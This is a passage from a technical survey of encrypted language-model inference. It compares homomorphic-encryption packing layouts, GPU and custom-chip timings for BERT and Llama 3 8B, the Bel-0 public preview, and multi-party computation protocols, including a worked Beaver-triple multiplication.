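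A good layout can remove much of that work. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MOAI*, put each column of a matrix in its own ciphertext, so that one ciphertext holds the same feature for every token. They then compute the attention scores diagonal by diagonal with the formula

Diagⱼ(QKᵀ) = Σᵢ qᵢ ⊙ Rotⱼ(kᵢ)

where qᵢ and kᵢ are column i of the queries and keys, Rotⱼ rotates by j places, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. For j = 1, the first slot contains the score of the first token's query against the second token's key, the next slot contains the second token's query against the third token's key, and so on. The server never has to transpose K under encryption.

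The output also suits softmax because all the scores for a given token are in the same slot of different ciphertexts, so the server can sum them without rotations. Together with a similar reduction in normalisation, this removes 2,448 rotations from BERT-base. Multiplying the diagonals by the columns of V gives columns again, the format the next step needs.

### How the main systems pack their data

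With column packing, multiplying by weights also takes very little computation. Each output column is a weighted sum of input columns, so the server multiplies whole ciphertexts by single numbers and adds them, with no rotations. But 128 tokens fill only 128 slots, so Zhang and colleagues fill the rest with other inputs, up to 256 in all. Lim and colleagues explain that this requires one user with many queries or several users who share a key. A hospital could batch 256 of its own records this way, but a provider could not combine records from hospitals with separate keys.

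Zhang and colleagues report 9,648 rotations for all the matrix products in BERT-base, or 67 per attention head per layer. THOR uses 2.3 times as many. The formula above requires more than 67, because it rotates each of 64 key columns by many distances, so the reported count is almost certainly one input's share of the rotations for a full batch. Their time of 2.36 minutes per input is also amortised over the batch. If the batch has 256 inputs, the whole batch takes about ten hours.

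*THOR*, by Moon, Yoo and colleagues, uses a packing layout designed for a single input. It stores matrices as diagonals and puts several diagonals in each ciphertext, interleaving those from different attention heads to fill slots that would otherwise be empty. The server has to change formats between some steps. When Fan and colleagues adapted this layout to a model of Llama's size, weight preparation was slow because their adaptation tied each encoded piece of the weight matrices to a particular position in the ciphertexts. One layer needed 425,984 such pieces. Fan and colleagues' own layout lets several ciphertexts share the same encoded weights, which cut the preparation time in one layer from 30.33 seconds to 1.07.

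*Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* encodes numbers in a polynomial's coefficients instead of its slots for products with weights. The server can then apply a weight matrix with ordinary matrix multiplication on the coefficients, for which fast libraries exist, even with very few levels left. Softmax and other entry-by-entry steps still need slots, and converting between the two encodings uses levels. The system converts back to slots during a bootstrap, which has to move values between coefficients and slots anyway.

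| System | Layout | Main saving | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon and colleagues | Several diagonals per ciphertext | Handles one input at a time | Format changes; costly weight preparation at Llama's size |
| Zhang and colleagues | One feature of every token, for up to 256 inputs | No rotations for weight products | Needs a full batch under one key |
| Fan and colleagues | Values ordered by feature between layers | Reuses encoded weights | Spends 1.27 seconds per layer on changing layouts |
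| *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* | Coefficients for weight products, slots elsewhere | Uses ordinary matrix libraries | Conversions use levels |
| Yu and colleagues | One token's vector, spaced out | Few rotations per token in decode | Inefficient for prefill |

### One token through decode

The layouts for prefill don't suit decode well, because the key-value cache grows by one token at a time and repacking it at every step would be too slow. Yu and colleagues designed Cachemir to address this problem.

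Each new token enters a layer as one ciphertext with its 4,096 numbers spaced eight slots apart. The server computes the query, key and value at level 4, then rotates the query and key according to the token's position, which also masks out their unwanted slots. Each ciphertext in the key cache holds the interleaved keys of eight tokens, so the server shifts the new key into the next free position and adds it. Every eighth token starts a new ciphertext.

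To compute the attention scores, the server fills the gaps in the query's ciphertext with seven more copies of the query and multiplies the result by each ciphertext of keys. It sums the products within each head by repeated rotation, then gathers all the scores in one ciphertext. With 32 heads and 1,024 tokens, the scores fill all 32,768 of its slots.

The cache stores values differently from keys. It spreads each value vector over 128 ciphertexts, arranged so that multiplying by the softmax output gives a vector with the spacing the next weight matrix requires. To add a new value vector, the server performs 128 multiplications by masks.

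At 1,024 tokens, each layer has 128 ciphertexts of keys and 128 of values, for a total of 8,192 across the model. Yu and colleagues put the cache at about 17 GB, compared with 0.13 GB in ordinary inference. Each ciphertext takes only about 2 MB because the cache is kept at a low level, where few primes remain. The cache could probably be smaller, because the layout they describe has room for 4,096 key numbers per token, while the eight key heads of Llama 3 8B produce only 1,024.

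The server bootstraps the ciphertext at four points in each layer, restoring it to level 9 before softmax, level 7 before the output projection, level 13 before SiLU and level 7 before the last normalisation. Each level is only as high as the following steps require. Bootstrapping takes 1.78 of the 3.02 seconds per layer on the A100. Each bootstrap takes 85 to 126 milliseconds, which implies 14 to 21 bootstraps per layer, so some of the four points must involve several. The whole model needs roughly 450 to 670 bootstraps per token.

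Yu and colleagues' method for placing bootstraps cut the total time for a layer by about 9%, because other steps now run at lower levels. Bootstrapping itself takes 360.2 CPU-seconds per layer with or without the new placement. They say the method makes bootstrapping 1.98 times as fast, but that figure is the speedup of the placement program, which runs in 234 milliseconds instead of 463.

Making the nonlinear steps shallower reduces bootstrapping. *ELLMo* (Guzelhan, Daksha and colleagues, 2026) cuts it by up to 46% by simplifying softmax and normalisation, although the researchers tested the method on BERT-Tiny, a very small model.

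### Choosing the next token

After the last layer, the server multiplies the token's vector by a matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary. For Llama 3 8B this takes about 525 million multiplications, 2.4 times as many as multiplying by the weights of one layer. The time that Cachemir reports, 1.61 minutes per token, is 32 times the time for one layer, so it doesn't include this step.

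If the client chooses the token, the server returns the scores in four ciphertexts. The client can then use any sampling method, but it must hold the table of token vectors, which is about 1 GB at two bytes per number.

Choosing the next token is harder under encryption because picking the highest score requires comparisons. Lim and colleagues describe a shift from this approach towards random sampling. The Hyperion system, for example, turns the scores into cumulative probabilities and finds where a random number falls among them, which takes much less computation than finding the highest score. The server must then look up the chosen token's vector while the choice is still encrypted, in effect by multiplying the whole table of vectors by an encrypted vector that contains a single 1. The server also cannot detect when the model has produced its end-of-text marker, so it has to generate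 a fixed number of tokens or ask the client when to stop.

### Estimating latency from operation counts

A simple model predicts the running time of an encrypted computation fairly well:

latency ≈ sum over all operations of (number of operations at each level × measured time at that level)

The attention scores in Cachemir are a good test of estimating running time from operation counts. With 512 tokens in the cache, there are 64 ciphertexts of keys. Each needs seven rotations and one multiplication by another ciphertext, for a total of 448 rotations and 64 multiplications. Multiplying these counts by the measured operation times gives an estimate of 88 milliseconds at level 1 and 126 at level 4. Yu and colleagues report 90 milliseconds at level 2.

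The same calculation gives about 170 milliseconds for the query, key and value projections, compared with a reported 150. Rotations account for only about a fifth of that time. Once a layout has removed most of the rotations, the hundreds of multiplications by encoded weights take longer than the rotations that remain.

The formula's main omission is memory. In Cachemir, the encoded weights of Llama 3 8B take up hundreds of gigabytes, but an A100 has 80 GB. For every token, the server has to either copy the weights from main memory, which takes at least three seconds per 100 GB over the GPU's standard connection, or encode them again. Encoding would add roughly half a minute per token at the rate Fan and colleagues achieved. Cachemir's breakdown of a layer has no entry for copying or encoding the weights.

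With several GPUs, latency also depends on the order of operations. You et al. calculate a lower bound on latency as the larger of two times: the time the busiest component needs to finish its work, and the time the longest chain of sequential steps takes. Softmax and normalisation contain bootstraps that must run in sequence, so adding GPUs can't shorten that chain much. Eight A100s completed a single bootstrap only 1.75 times as fast as one A100.

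The formula is useful for planning, but its results are estimates. Yu and colleagues report that Cachemir is 49 times as fast as MOAI and 67 times as fast as THOR on a CPU. They calculated the older systems' times from operation counts instead of running them. Most of the advantage comes from having a cache, since the older designs recompute every earlier token. Adding a cache without Cachemir's other improvements gives speedups of 28 times over MOAI and 39 times over THOR.

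### Lookup tables in the TFHE family

Schemes in the TFHE family evaluate nonlinear functions with lookup tables. They encrypt small integers, typically of a few bits, with one integer in each ciphertext. A table for 4-bit inputs has 16 entries and can represent any function of those inputs exactly, including comparisons. Bootstrapping applies the table and removes the ciphertext's accumulated noise in the same step, so there is no need to conserve levels.

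Lookups are difficult to use in large models because so many are needed. Each takes on the order of ten milliseconds on a processor core. For each token, the 14,336 SiLU evaluations in one Llama 3 8B layer would take more than two minutes of core time, and those in all 32 layers would take about 76 minutes. GPUs can run many lookups in parallel, but CKKS refreshes 32,768 numbers with one 126-millisecond bootstrap, or about four microseconds per number.

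Lookup tables also limit precision, because each additional input bit doubles the size of the table. Adding up 4,096 products of 8-bit numbers can produce a 28-bit result, far too large for a single lookup. Developers have to round the model's numbers to very few bits, or split each number into digits and use several tables. Zhang and colleagues' LEAF system combines lookups during bootstrapping with encrypted matrix products, but it covers only the feed-forward block of a transformer.

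## Measured speed of homomorphic inference on CPUs, GPUs, FPGAs and custom chips

In December 2025, a research system took 134 seconds to process a 128-token prompt with Llama 3 8B under homomorphic encryption. A public preview, available since 30 November 2026, starts answering a prompt of that length in about five seconds and then produces 1.7 tokens per second. Both used eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, so the gain came from better algorithms and software. Published results for FPGAs and custom chips are for much smaller models.

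### Early results on BERT and GPT-2

Most early work used BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters. BERT reads text rather than generating it, so each input needs only one pass. On a 48-core CPU, one encrypted pass takes about 17 hours, according to the paper that proposed the Cinnamon FHE chip and used this CPU time as a baseline.

NEXUS, published in 2024, was an early design in which the client only sends the input and receives the result. Its feed-forward block took 5,378 seconds for a batch of up to 32 inputs. Fan and colleagues point out that NEXUS did not include the conversions between its packing formats in a complete run, so its timings are for separate steps. *EncryptedLLM* (De Castro, Escudero and colleagues, 2025) ran an encrypted pass of GPT-2 more than 200 times as fast on a GPU as on a CPU.

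THOR cut BERT-base inference to 602 seconds for one input on an A100 GPU. Fan and colleagues describe this as an end-to-end run, but Jayashankar and colleagues list THOR among the systems whose reported times are sums of separate component times.

You et al. later ran THOR's method on the same GPU, an A100. With Jayashankar et al.'s Cerium software framework, it took 5.16 seconds per layer, or 62 seconds for all 12 layers. With TurboFHE, You et al.'s own compiler, the whole model took 24.6 seconds, a 24-fold gain over THOR's original 602 seconds. They kept THOR's packing, polynomials and encryption parameters, so the gain came almost entirely from how the software used the GPU.

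There was that much room for improvement because a basic FHE operation takes a GPU only 5 to 10 microseconds. If the software launches each operation separately, the GPU spends much of its time waiting for instructions, and it writes every intermediate result to memory and then reads it back. Cerium and TurboFHE merge many operations into one larger GPU program and record long sequences in advance, so that one command starts a whole sequence. They also plan memory use before the run. Jayashankar and colleagues found that allocating and freeing memory during a run can double the running time.

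TurboFHE runs BERT-base on a single input in 8.1 seconds with eight RTX 5090s and 4.94 seconds with eight H100s. Shokri and Tsoutsos report 7.04 seconds for an RTX 5090, but that figure is the total time for a batch of 256 inputs divided by 256.

### Timings for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters

Four research systems and one company's preview account for most of the published timings at this size. Cerium and TurboFHE are general frameworks for running encrypted programs. Themis is Fan and colleagues' system for Llama 3 8B. Sylph is You and colleagues' name for a later version of the system in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, and the table uses that name for all versions. Bel-0 is the preview, from the Belgian company Belfort. The table also includes THOR and Cachemir for comparison.

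| System | Model | Encrypted prompt | Hardware | Prefill | Each later token | Executed or estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| THOR | BERT-base | 128 tokens | 1 A100 | 602 s | Does not generate | Disputed: full run or sum of components |
| TurboFHE, THOR's method | BERT-base | 128 tokens | 1 A100 | 24.6 s | Does not generate | Executed |
| Cerium, 2025 | Llama 3 8B | 128 tokens | 8 H100s | 295 s | – | Executed |
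| Cerium, 2025 | Llama 3 8B | 128 tokens | 8 B200s | 134 s | – | Executed |
| Cerium, 2026 | Llama 3 8B | 128 tokens | Several Nvidia GPUs | 43 s | – | Executed |
| Sylph, January 2026 | Llama 2 7B | Last 128 of up to 4,096 tokens | 8 RTX 4090s | 85 s | 33 s | Reported as an end-to-end implementation |
| Sylph, conference slides | Llama 2 7B or Llama 3 8B | 128 tokens | 8 RTX 5090s | 15 s | 1 s | Not stated |
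| Themis | Llama 3 8B | 128 tokens | 1 H100 | 366.4 s | – | Executed, all 32 layers |
| TurboFHE, Sylph's method | Llama 3 8B | 128 tokens, plus 2 public ones | 8 RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 s | – | Executed |
| Cachemir | Llama 3 8B | – | 1 A100 | – | 97 s | Estimated: one layer multiplied by 32 |
| Bel-0 | Llama 3.1 8B | Up to 128 tokens | 8 B200s | 4.8 s to first token | 0.6 s | Public preview; company's figures |

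All of these prefill times are for inputs of at most 128 encrypted tokens, which is about 100 words of English. A hospital record of 4,096 tokens is 32 times that length. Only Sylph and Bel-0 have figures for both prefill and decode.

### Why Cerium has several times for one model

Papers that compare their results with Cerium's quote either 295 seconds for eight H100s or 134 seconds for eight B200s, a newer generation of GPU. Both times come from the 2025 version and are for the same 128-token task. A competitor can make its speedup look 2.2 times as large by using the H100 time.

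Both figures are now out of date. The version that Jayashankar et al. presented in autumn 2026 takes 43 seconds. You et al. ran the open-source release on H100s and measured 10.57 seconds per layer on one GPU. Eight GPUs were 5.64 times as fast, which works out at 1.87 seconds per layer, or 60 seconds for all 32 layers. The earlier time on the same type of GPU was 295 seconds.

Memory was a major obstacle for Cerium. Jayashankar and colleagues calculate that encrypted inference with Llama 3 8B needs 112 TB of memory, mostly for the encoded weights. That is about 14 KB per parameter, compared with two bytes in ordinary inference. BERT-base needs 1.5 TB.

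Cerium shrinks the 112 TB of weights by a factor of more than 100 without losing any information. Many of the weight vectors repeat the same values across the slots, and a vector that repeats many times becomes a polynomial whose coefficients are mostly zero. The programmer declares how often each vector repeats, and the compiler stores only the coefficients it needs. Copying 112 TB to a GPU over a 63 GB/s connection would take half an hour. Copying a hundredth of that would take about 18 seconds, or just over two seconds if eight GPUs each loaded an eighth.

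### Sylph's public context and private question

The January version of Sylph leaves most of a long prompt unencrypted. In an example from the *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* conference slides, a user looking for a tea house in Taipei discusses preferences with the model without encryption and encrypts only the last message, which says where they will be and when.

The server first runs ordinary prefill on the public part of the prompt and stores the resulting attention keys and values unencrypted. It then processes the encrypted part. To apply an encrypted query to the stored keys, the server multiplies a ciphertext by known numbers, so only attention among the private tokens requires multiplying two encrypted matrices, which is slower.

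A 100-token answer takes 56 minutes at 85 seconds for prefill and 33 seconds for each later token, but less than two minutes at the 15 seconds and one second given on the conference slides. The newer GPUs explain only a small part of the difference. An RTX 5090 has about 2.5 times the integer throughput of an RTX 4090, 1.8 times the memory bandwidth and four times the connection speed in the systems that You and colleagues tested, but the time per later token fell by a factor of 33.

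The slides don't explain the rest, nor do they state the length of the public context in the faster run or whether the one second includes choosing the next token. It is also unclear which model was run, because the title names Llama 2 7B while another slide names Llama 3 8B and gives it a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is Llama 2's. The figures come from experienced researchers and are probably sound, but it is harder to tell what they cover than with a published paper.

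You et al. quote prefill times for Sylph of 116 seconds on one RTX PRO 6000 and 20 seconds on several GPUs. Sylph's source code is not public, so they rebuilt the method from the Sylph paper. Their version took 85.3 seconds on one of these GPUs and 21.6 seconds on eight. This is independent evidence that the method can reach roughly the reported speed, at least for prefill.

### Three programs on one H100

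Inference time on a single GPU depends heavily on the encrypted program. For 128 tokens on one H100, Themis takes 366.4 seconds. Cerium's program would take about 338 seconds if all 32 layers took as long as the one You and colleagues measured. Their version of Sylph takes 94.5 seconds.

The gap between Cerium and Sylph is probably due to the algorithms. When You and colleagues ran Cerium's program with their own compiler, one layer took 10.61 seconds, almost the same as with Cerium's compiler, so the two compilers are about equally good on one GPU. With the same compiler and hardware, Sylph's method is 3.6 times as fast, so the difference must come from its packing, approximations and encryption parameters.

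Themis is slower, but it fits on one H100 GPU, with memory use peaking at 58.9 GiB out of 80 GB. Fan and colleagues ran all 32 layers in sequence with the real weights and published the code. Their time covers only the server's work.

### Why eight GPUs are only four times as fast as one

You and colleagues measured Llama 3 8B prefill on up to eight GPUs of several types. These are their times for the RTX PRO 6000, with the speedup and the total GPU time calculated from them:

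| GPUs | Time (s) | Speedup | Total GPU time (GPU-seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.3 | 1.0 | 85 |
| 2 | 52.5 | 1.6 | 105 |
| 4 | 30.6 | 2.8 | 122 |
| 8 | 21.6 | 3.9 | 173 |

Going from four GPUs to eight cuts the wait by 29% but raises the total GPU time by 41%. An operator who rents GPUs by the hour would pay about twice as much per prompt with eight as with one. The other GPU types scale almost identically, with speedups of 3.7 to 3.8 on eight GPUs.

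One reason is that GPUs have to exchange data. The software can split the work in two ways, one of which is to give each GPU different ciphertexts. Several GPUs may then need the same intermediate results, and each must either recompute them or receive a copy. In an example from You and colleagues, the query, key and value projections share 64 rotated ciphertexts. A full ciphertext in their bootstrapping benchmark is 25 MB. Sending 64 of that size over a 63 GB/s connection would take 25 milliseconds, longer than a whole bootstrap on an H100.

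The software can also split a single ciphertext, giving each GPU the remainders for some of the primes. Most of the arithmetic handles each prime separately, so the GPUs can do it independently. But every key switch converts numbers from one set of primes to another, which requires each GPU to get data from the others.

With slow connections, this exchange can take longer than the computation it saves. You et al. ran one bootstrapping program on H100s that had fast links only within pairs. Two GPUs took 14.4 milliseconds, while four took 17.1 because data had to cross the slower connection between the pairs. On RTX 4090s, whose connections are slower still, TurboFHE's planner didn't split bootstraps, so eight cards complete one bootstrap in 33.5 milliseconds, the same as one card.

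The other reason is the chains of bootstraps in softmax and normalisation, which extra GPUs can't shorten much. Amdahl's law estimates the effect by dividing the work into a part that GPUs can share and a fixed part that they can't. The times for four and eight GPUs fit a fixed part of about 15% of the single-GPU time, or roughly 12 seconds. If that holds for larger numbers of GPUs, prefill with this program would take at least roughly 12 seconds on any number of RTX PRO 6000s.

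With TurboFHE, Cerium's program takes about 55 seconds on eight H100s and Sylph's takes 25.3, even though Cerium's scales better. Cerium's program runs 6.2 times as fast on eight H100s as on one, while Sylph's runs 3.7 times as fast, partly because Cerium's has more work to divide.

Scheduling can also leave GPUs waiting. When You and colleagues traced Cerium on eight H100s, one GPU was waiting 54% of the time because the hand-written plan used only seven GPUs for part of the feed-forward block. TurboFHE's automatic plan reduced waiting to between 11% and 23% on each GPU and was about 10% faster overall.

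### Bel-0, the first public preview

Belfort, a spin-off from the COSIC cryptography group at KU Leuven, released Bel-0 on 30 November 2026. Its chief executive announced a speed of two tokens per second for Llama 3.1 8B on eight B200s (De Poorter, 2026, *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*). Belfort's *Current limitations* gives the more precise figure of 1.7. All performance figures for Bel-0 come from the company, although anyone can time the preview.

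Faisal (2026) reports in *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts* that Bel-0 uses CKKS and the model's original weights, and runs all 32 layers under encryption. The server also chooses each next token under encryption, a step that Lim and colleagues had counted as unsolved. Over 304,061 tokens, Bel-0 chose a different token from the unencrypted model about 85 times (0.028%).

With Bel-0, the first token arrives after 4.8 seconds, and an answer of 100 tokens takes about 63 seconds. Prompts can have up to 128 tokens, and the prompt and answer together up to 513. The longest answer to a full-length prompt is therefore 385 tokens, which takes just under four minutes. Each conversation is limited to one prompt and one answer because Bel-0 keeps no history.

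These limits would take time to raise. The encrypted key-value cache must stay in GPU memory and grows with each new token. Belfort says that extending the context would require splitting the prompt and the cache across several ciphertexts, making attention work across them, and retuning the precision of the encrypted computation. It considers this an engineering problem rather than an open research question.

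The preview also doesn't yet give users the privacy that FHE is meant to provide. All users share one secret key, and Belfort has published the seed that generates it, so Belfort can read the prompts and anyone who intercepts a ciphertext can decrypt it. De Poorter's announcement says that only the user holds the key, but that describes the intended product, not the preview. Belfort tells people to use only test data.

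The company chose a shared key because the server needs a separate set of evaluation keys, about 45 GB in size, for every secret key. Jayashankar and colleagues consider 10 to 50 GB typical. Faisal reports that generating the keys takes about an hour, and uploading them over a 100 Mbit/s connection would take about another hour. After this one-time step, a request and a streamed answer of 100 tokens use about 1.4 MB of traffic. Belfort says testers have already run Bel-0 with their own keys.

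Faisal puts the slowdown relative to the unencrypted model at about 70 times, which implies a baseline of roughly 120 tokens per second. That slowdown is far below the four orders of magnitude that Al Badawi and colleagues estimate, but the baseline is slow for this hardware. A B200 can read about 8 TB of memory per second, and the model's weights take up 16 GB, so one B200 could in principle produce up to 500 tokens per second for a single user. Bel-0 needs eight B200s to produce 1.7 tokens per second. It uses about 4.7 GPU-seconds per token, more than 2,000 times the 0.002 that the unencrypted model would need at that maximum speed. Ordinary services also spread the cost of each GPU over many simultaneous users, while Bel-0 handles one request at a time.

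### Is Bel-0 20 times as fast as academic systems?

De Poorter says in the announcement that Bel-0 is more than 20 times faster than the best academic prototypes. According to Faisal, the comparison is with Sylph at 0.083 tokens per second, or 12 seconds per token. Bel-0's 1.7 tokens per second is about 20.5 times that speed, and about 56 times the speed in the January paper, which was 33 seconds per token.

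The conference slides give a very different result. Sylph takes one second per token, only 1.7 times slower than Bel-0. It takes 15 seconds to start its answer, about three times as long as Bel-0's 4.8 seconds.

Sylph also used cheaper hardware. An RTX 5090 is a consumer card with 32 GB of memory and 1.79 TB/s of bandwidth, while a B200 has more than five times as much memory and over four times the bandwidth. That difference alone could account for Bel-0's lead. However, Bel-0 chooses its tokens under encryption and is available for anyone to test, and the slides don't show that either is true of Sylph. A fair comparison would require running both on the same GPUs with the same prompt and context length. Until someone does that, the 20-fold claim is best read as a comparison with one published version of Sylph on different hardware.

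Belfort's two claims to be first are also uncertain. Its chief technology officer, Michiel Van Beirendonck, says Bel-0 is the first to exceed one token per second, but Sylph's figure of one second per token is rounded, so Sylph may have done so first. The announcement also calls Bel-0 the first large language model to run entirely on encrypted data, but in September 2025 the computing hardware designer Cornami (2025) had announced the deployment of an FHE-based language model with the start-up DESILO. Bel-0 does have the highest published token rate for a model of this size.

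### FPGAs

An FPGA is a chip whose circuits a developer can rearrange after manufacture. It lets researchers test special-purpose hardware without paying to have a chip made, but it runs at a lower clock speed than a custom chip and has less room for arithmetic units.

FAB and Poseidon, both published in 2023, implement CKKS with bootstrapping on FPGA cards. FAB trained a logistic regression model, a simple statistical classifier. Poseidon's tests included a small recurrent network and ResNet-20, a small image classifier. Neither ran a transformer.

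The French company Zama's HPU is an open-source processor design for TFHE-style lookup tables. On an FPGA card it performs about 13,000 lookups per second. Llama 3 8B evaluates SiLU about 459,000 times per token, so even at one lookup per evaluation, the SiLU lookups alone would take 35 seconds. The same lookups would need 76 minutes of processor-core time on a CPU, but 35 seconds is still about 60 times as long as Bel-0 takes for a complete token.

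### Simulated chips

The best-known custom designs, including CraterLake, ARK, SHARP and Cinnamon, exist only as simulations. Their designers describe the circuits in detail, estimate the chip's size and power, and simulate how many clock cycles a program would take. Such estimates can be accurate, but nobody has had to make the chips work, cool them or connect them to real memory. Jayashankar and colleagues say these designs need the most advanced manufacturing and packaging, which currently cost too much for widespread production to be practical.

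Cinnamon is the only one of the four designs with a transformer result. It spreads the work over several chips and runs BERT-base inference in 1.67 seconds in simulation. The original tests of the other three used smaller workloads, such as ResNet-20 and logistic regression.

GPUs have come close to these simulated times. On small workloads, Jayashankar and colleagues' measured GPU times match CraterLake's simulated times and are within a factor of 2.3 of ARK's and 4.4 of Cinnamon's. Several of these researchers also worked on Cinnamon, so they had no obvious reason to understate what custom chips can do. For BERT-base, TurboFHE's 4.94 seconds on eight H100s is about three times Cinnamon's simulated time. A custom chip might still use much less power or cost less per answer, which these running times don't measure.

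### Fabricated chips

Intel presented a working FHE chip called Heracles in February 2026. Intel reported that the chip performs basic FHE operations roughly 1,000 to 5,000 times as fast as a server CPU. Its public demonstration was an encrypted database query in which a voter checks that a ballot was recorded correctly. Speedups on single operations don't translate directly into the speed of a language model, because running one also requires moving weights, keys and intermediate results.

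Niobium, an American company developing an FHE chip, offers a remote computing service called the Fog. A developer has written a question-answering program for it, *fhe-llm-demo*, in which both the question and the weights stay encrypted. The model has a single feed-forward block, vectors of 16 numbers and a vocabulary of 65 tokens, and it has memorised the answers to 20 questions. The developer calls it a capability demonstration and lists successful tests on a local CPU and in a simulator of the service. By comparison, Llama 3 8B uses vectors 256 times as long and has 32 layers with attention.

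### Memory bandwidth and custom hardware

Special-purpose circuits can speed up the arithmetic, but memory bandwidth still limits how quickly they receive data. Reading the 124 MB evaluation key for one rotation distance takes an H100 at least 37 microseconds. The cards used for FAB and Poseidon have a memory bandwidth of about 460 GB/s, so they would need at least 270 microseconds to read the same key.

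Chip designers try to avoid these reads. The simulated designs have hundreds of megabytes of on-chip memory, enough to hold a few large keys. ARK also reuses one key for several operations and generates some data on the chip as needed. Both techniques work best when a program uses few different rotation distances, so the packing has to suit the hardware.

Integer throughput can limit speed more than memory bandwidth does. In tests by You and colleagues, the RTX PRO 6000 completed Llama 3 8B prefill in 85.3 seconds and the H100 in 94.5 seconds. The H100 has twice the memory bandwidth, but the RTX PRO 6000 has 3.6 times the integer throughput, which evidently mattered more for this program. But for BERT-base, memory bandwidth gave the H100 its lead over the RTX 5090. A chip designed around one of these programs could be poorly balanced for the other.

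Memory capacity is a separate problem. Heracles has 48 GB of high-bandwidth memory, and one Bel-0 user's evaluation keys would take 45 GB of it. The remaining 3 GB would have to hold the ciphertexts and the encoded weights in use, and the other weights would have to be loaded over a much slower connection.

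## Splitting the computation between parties: methods and measured cost

Multi-party computation needs much less arithmetic than FHE, but the parties have to exchange messages at almost every step, so its speed depends on the network. Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026), in *Beyond Latency*, tested the two-server system SIGMA on BERT-base. It took 1.3 seconds over a very fast local network and 47 seconds over a slow link between distant sites, or 301 seconds over the slow link including preprocessing.

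### Multiplication with shares, worked through

To multiply 7 by 5 with a Beaver triple, two parties could hold these shares, with all arithmetic modulo 100:

| Secret | Party 1's share | Party 2's share | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 62 | 45 | 7 |
| y | 81 | 24 | 5 |
| a (random) | 50 | 53 | 3 |
| b (random) | 70 | 39 | 9 |
| c = ab | 11 | 16 | 27 |

Each party subtracts its share of a from its share of x, which gives 12 and 92. They exchange these numbers and add them modulo 100, so both learn d = x − a = 4. They do the same with y and b, get 11 and 85, and learn e = y − b = 96, which is the same as −4 modulo 100.

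Each party then computes its share of c + db + ea. Only party 1 adds de, because the term would otherwise count twice. Party 1 gets 11 + 280 − 200 − 16 = 75. Party 2 gets 16 + 156 − 212 = −40, which is 60 modulo 100. Neither party has seen x, y or the product, but their results add up to 135, which is 35 modulo 100, or 7 × 5.

The same procedure works for whole matrices. To multiply a 128-by-768 matrix by a 768-by-768 one, each server sends about 690,000 numbers in a single round, although the product takes 75 million multiplications. If both servers know the weights, they can multiply by them without exchanging messages.

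### Why comparison, truncation and exponentials take several rounds

Like CKKS, these protocols store fractions as whole numbers at a fixed scale and have to scale down every product. At a scale of 100, 1.5 and 2.25 are stored as 150 and 225. Their product is 33,750, and the parties must drop the last two digits to return to the original scale.

The parties can't simply do this to their own shares. Suppose the modulus is one million and the shares are 600,000 and 433,750. Shortened, they become 6,000 and 4,337, which add up to 10,337 instead of 337. The original shares add up to more than a million, and shortening them turns that extra million into an extra 10,000. To correct the result, the parties have to find out whether the sum of their shares passed the modulus, without revealing the shares. Some methods skip this step to save work, but they occasionally produce a wildly wrong number.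 EncFormer, by Zhu and colleagues, uses an interactive protocol and 43-bit numbers, with 13 bits for the fraction.

Checking for such a wrap-around is a comparison, which depends on individual bits. A common approach, which Huang and colleagues tested in an optimised version of the CrypTen library, converts the shares into shares of each bit. To do this, the parties in effect add their two shares in binary, using a small Beaver multiplication for every AND of two secret bits. A carry from the lowest bit can change the highest, so some of these multiplications must wait for others. For a 64-bit number, even a well-arranged circuit needs about six successive steps.

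Softmax combines many such steps. To keep the exponentials from overflowing, the parties first find the largest score in each row. They compare scores in pairs and keep the larger of each pair, so 128 scores take seven successive stages, each with several rounds. If the parties use the approximation common under CKKS, the exponential then takes seven or eight squarings in sequence, and they scale down after each one. Dividing by the sum adds more rounds. According to Huang and colleagues, finding the maximum accounts for less than a fifth of the total overhead for a single input.

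### Two-party hybrids

Hybrid systems use FHE for matrix products with known weights, which suit it well, and MPC for comparisons, which it can do exactly. The only parties are the client and the server, so the client doesn't need to trust a second operator.

The server applies the weights to the client's ciphertext, as in pure FHE. Before a nonlinear step, it adds a random number r to each encrypted value x and sends the encrypted sum to the client, which decrypts it. The client now has x + r and the server has −r, which are additive shares of x. They run an MPC protocol on these shares to compute the nonlinear step. The client then encrypts its share of the result and sends it back, and the server adds its own. The new ciphertext has its full number of levels, so the server never has to bootstrap.

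Iron, published in 2022, applied this division of work to BERT. BOLT improved the packing and the conversions, and BumbleBee reduced the traffic further. *Breaking the Layer Barrier* (Xu et al., 2025) reports that earlier hybrids needed 60 GB of traffic for one BERT-base inference. Its system, BLB, merges operations to reduce the number of conversions.

EncFormer reduces the data sent in each conversion. A CKKS slot can hold a complex number, so EncFormer puts one vector in the real parts and another in the imaginary parts. It also drops unneeded primes from the ciphertext before sending it. In a test with two vectors, these changes cut the data from 21 MB to 6.4 MB.

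Zhu and colleagues give these times for one 128-token input to BERT-base:

| System | 1 Gbit/s, 0.3 ms | 400 Mbit/s, 4 ms | 100 Mbit/s, 4 ms | 100 Mbit/s, 80 ms | MPC traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLT | 15.5 min | 18.5 min | 77.9 min | 122.7 min | 63.6 GB |
| BumbleBee | 4.3 min | 6.2 min | 11.6 min | 21.3 min | 5.8 GB |
| BLB | 2.5 min | 3.8 min | 6.6 min | 13.2 min | 3.0 GB |
| EncFormer | 2.1 min | 2.9 min | 4.6 min | 8.9 min | 2.2 GB |

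The traffic figures leave out the conversions, which add about 10% for EncFormer. The times for the older systems come from their own papers and were measured on the hardware used there. *FuseFSS* reran BOLT on CPUs, where it took five to six minutes and sent 58 GB. The two parties probably ran on one machine, because sending 58 GB at 1 Gbit/s would alone take nearly eight minutes.

Unprotected BERT-base takes about 4.5 milliseconds on an A100, the GPU that EncFormer uses for its encrypted steps. The slowdown of roughly 30,000 times that Zhu and colleagues give applies only to the fastest network in the table. EncFormer takes 8.9 minutes, about 119,000 times as long as the unprotected model.

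They also compared their hybrid approach with pure FHE, using the same encryption library for both. The hybrid took 180 seconds on a local network, while the FHE systems THOR and Powerformer took 623 and 344 seconds. More than half of THOR's time was spent on bootstrapping, which the hybrid avoids.

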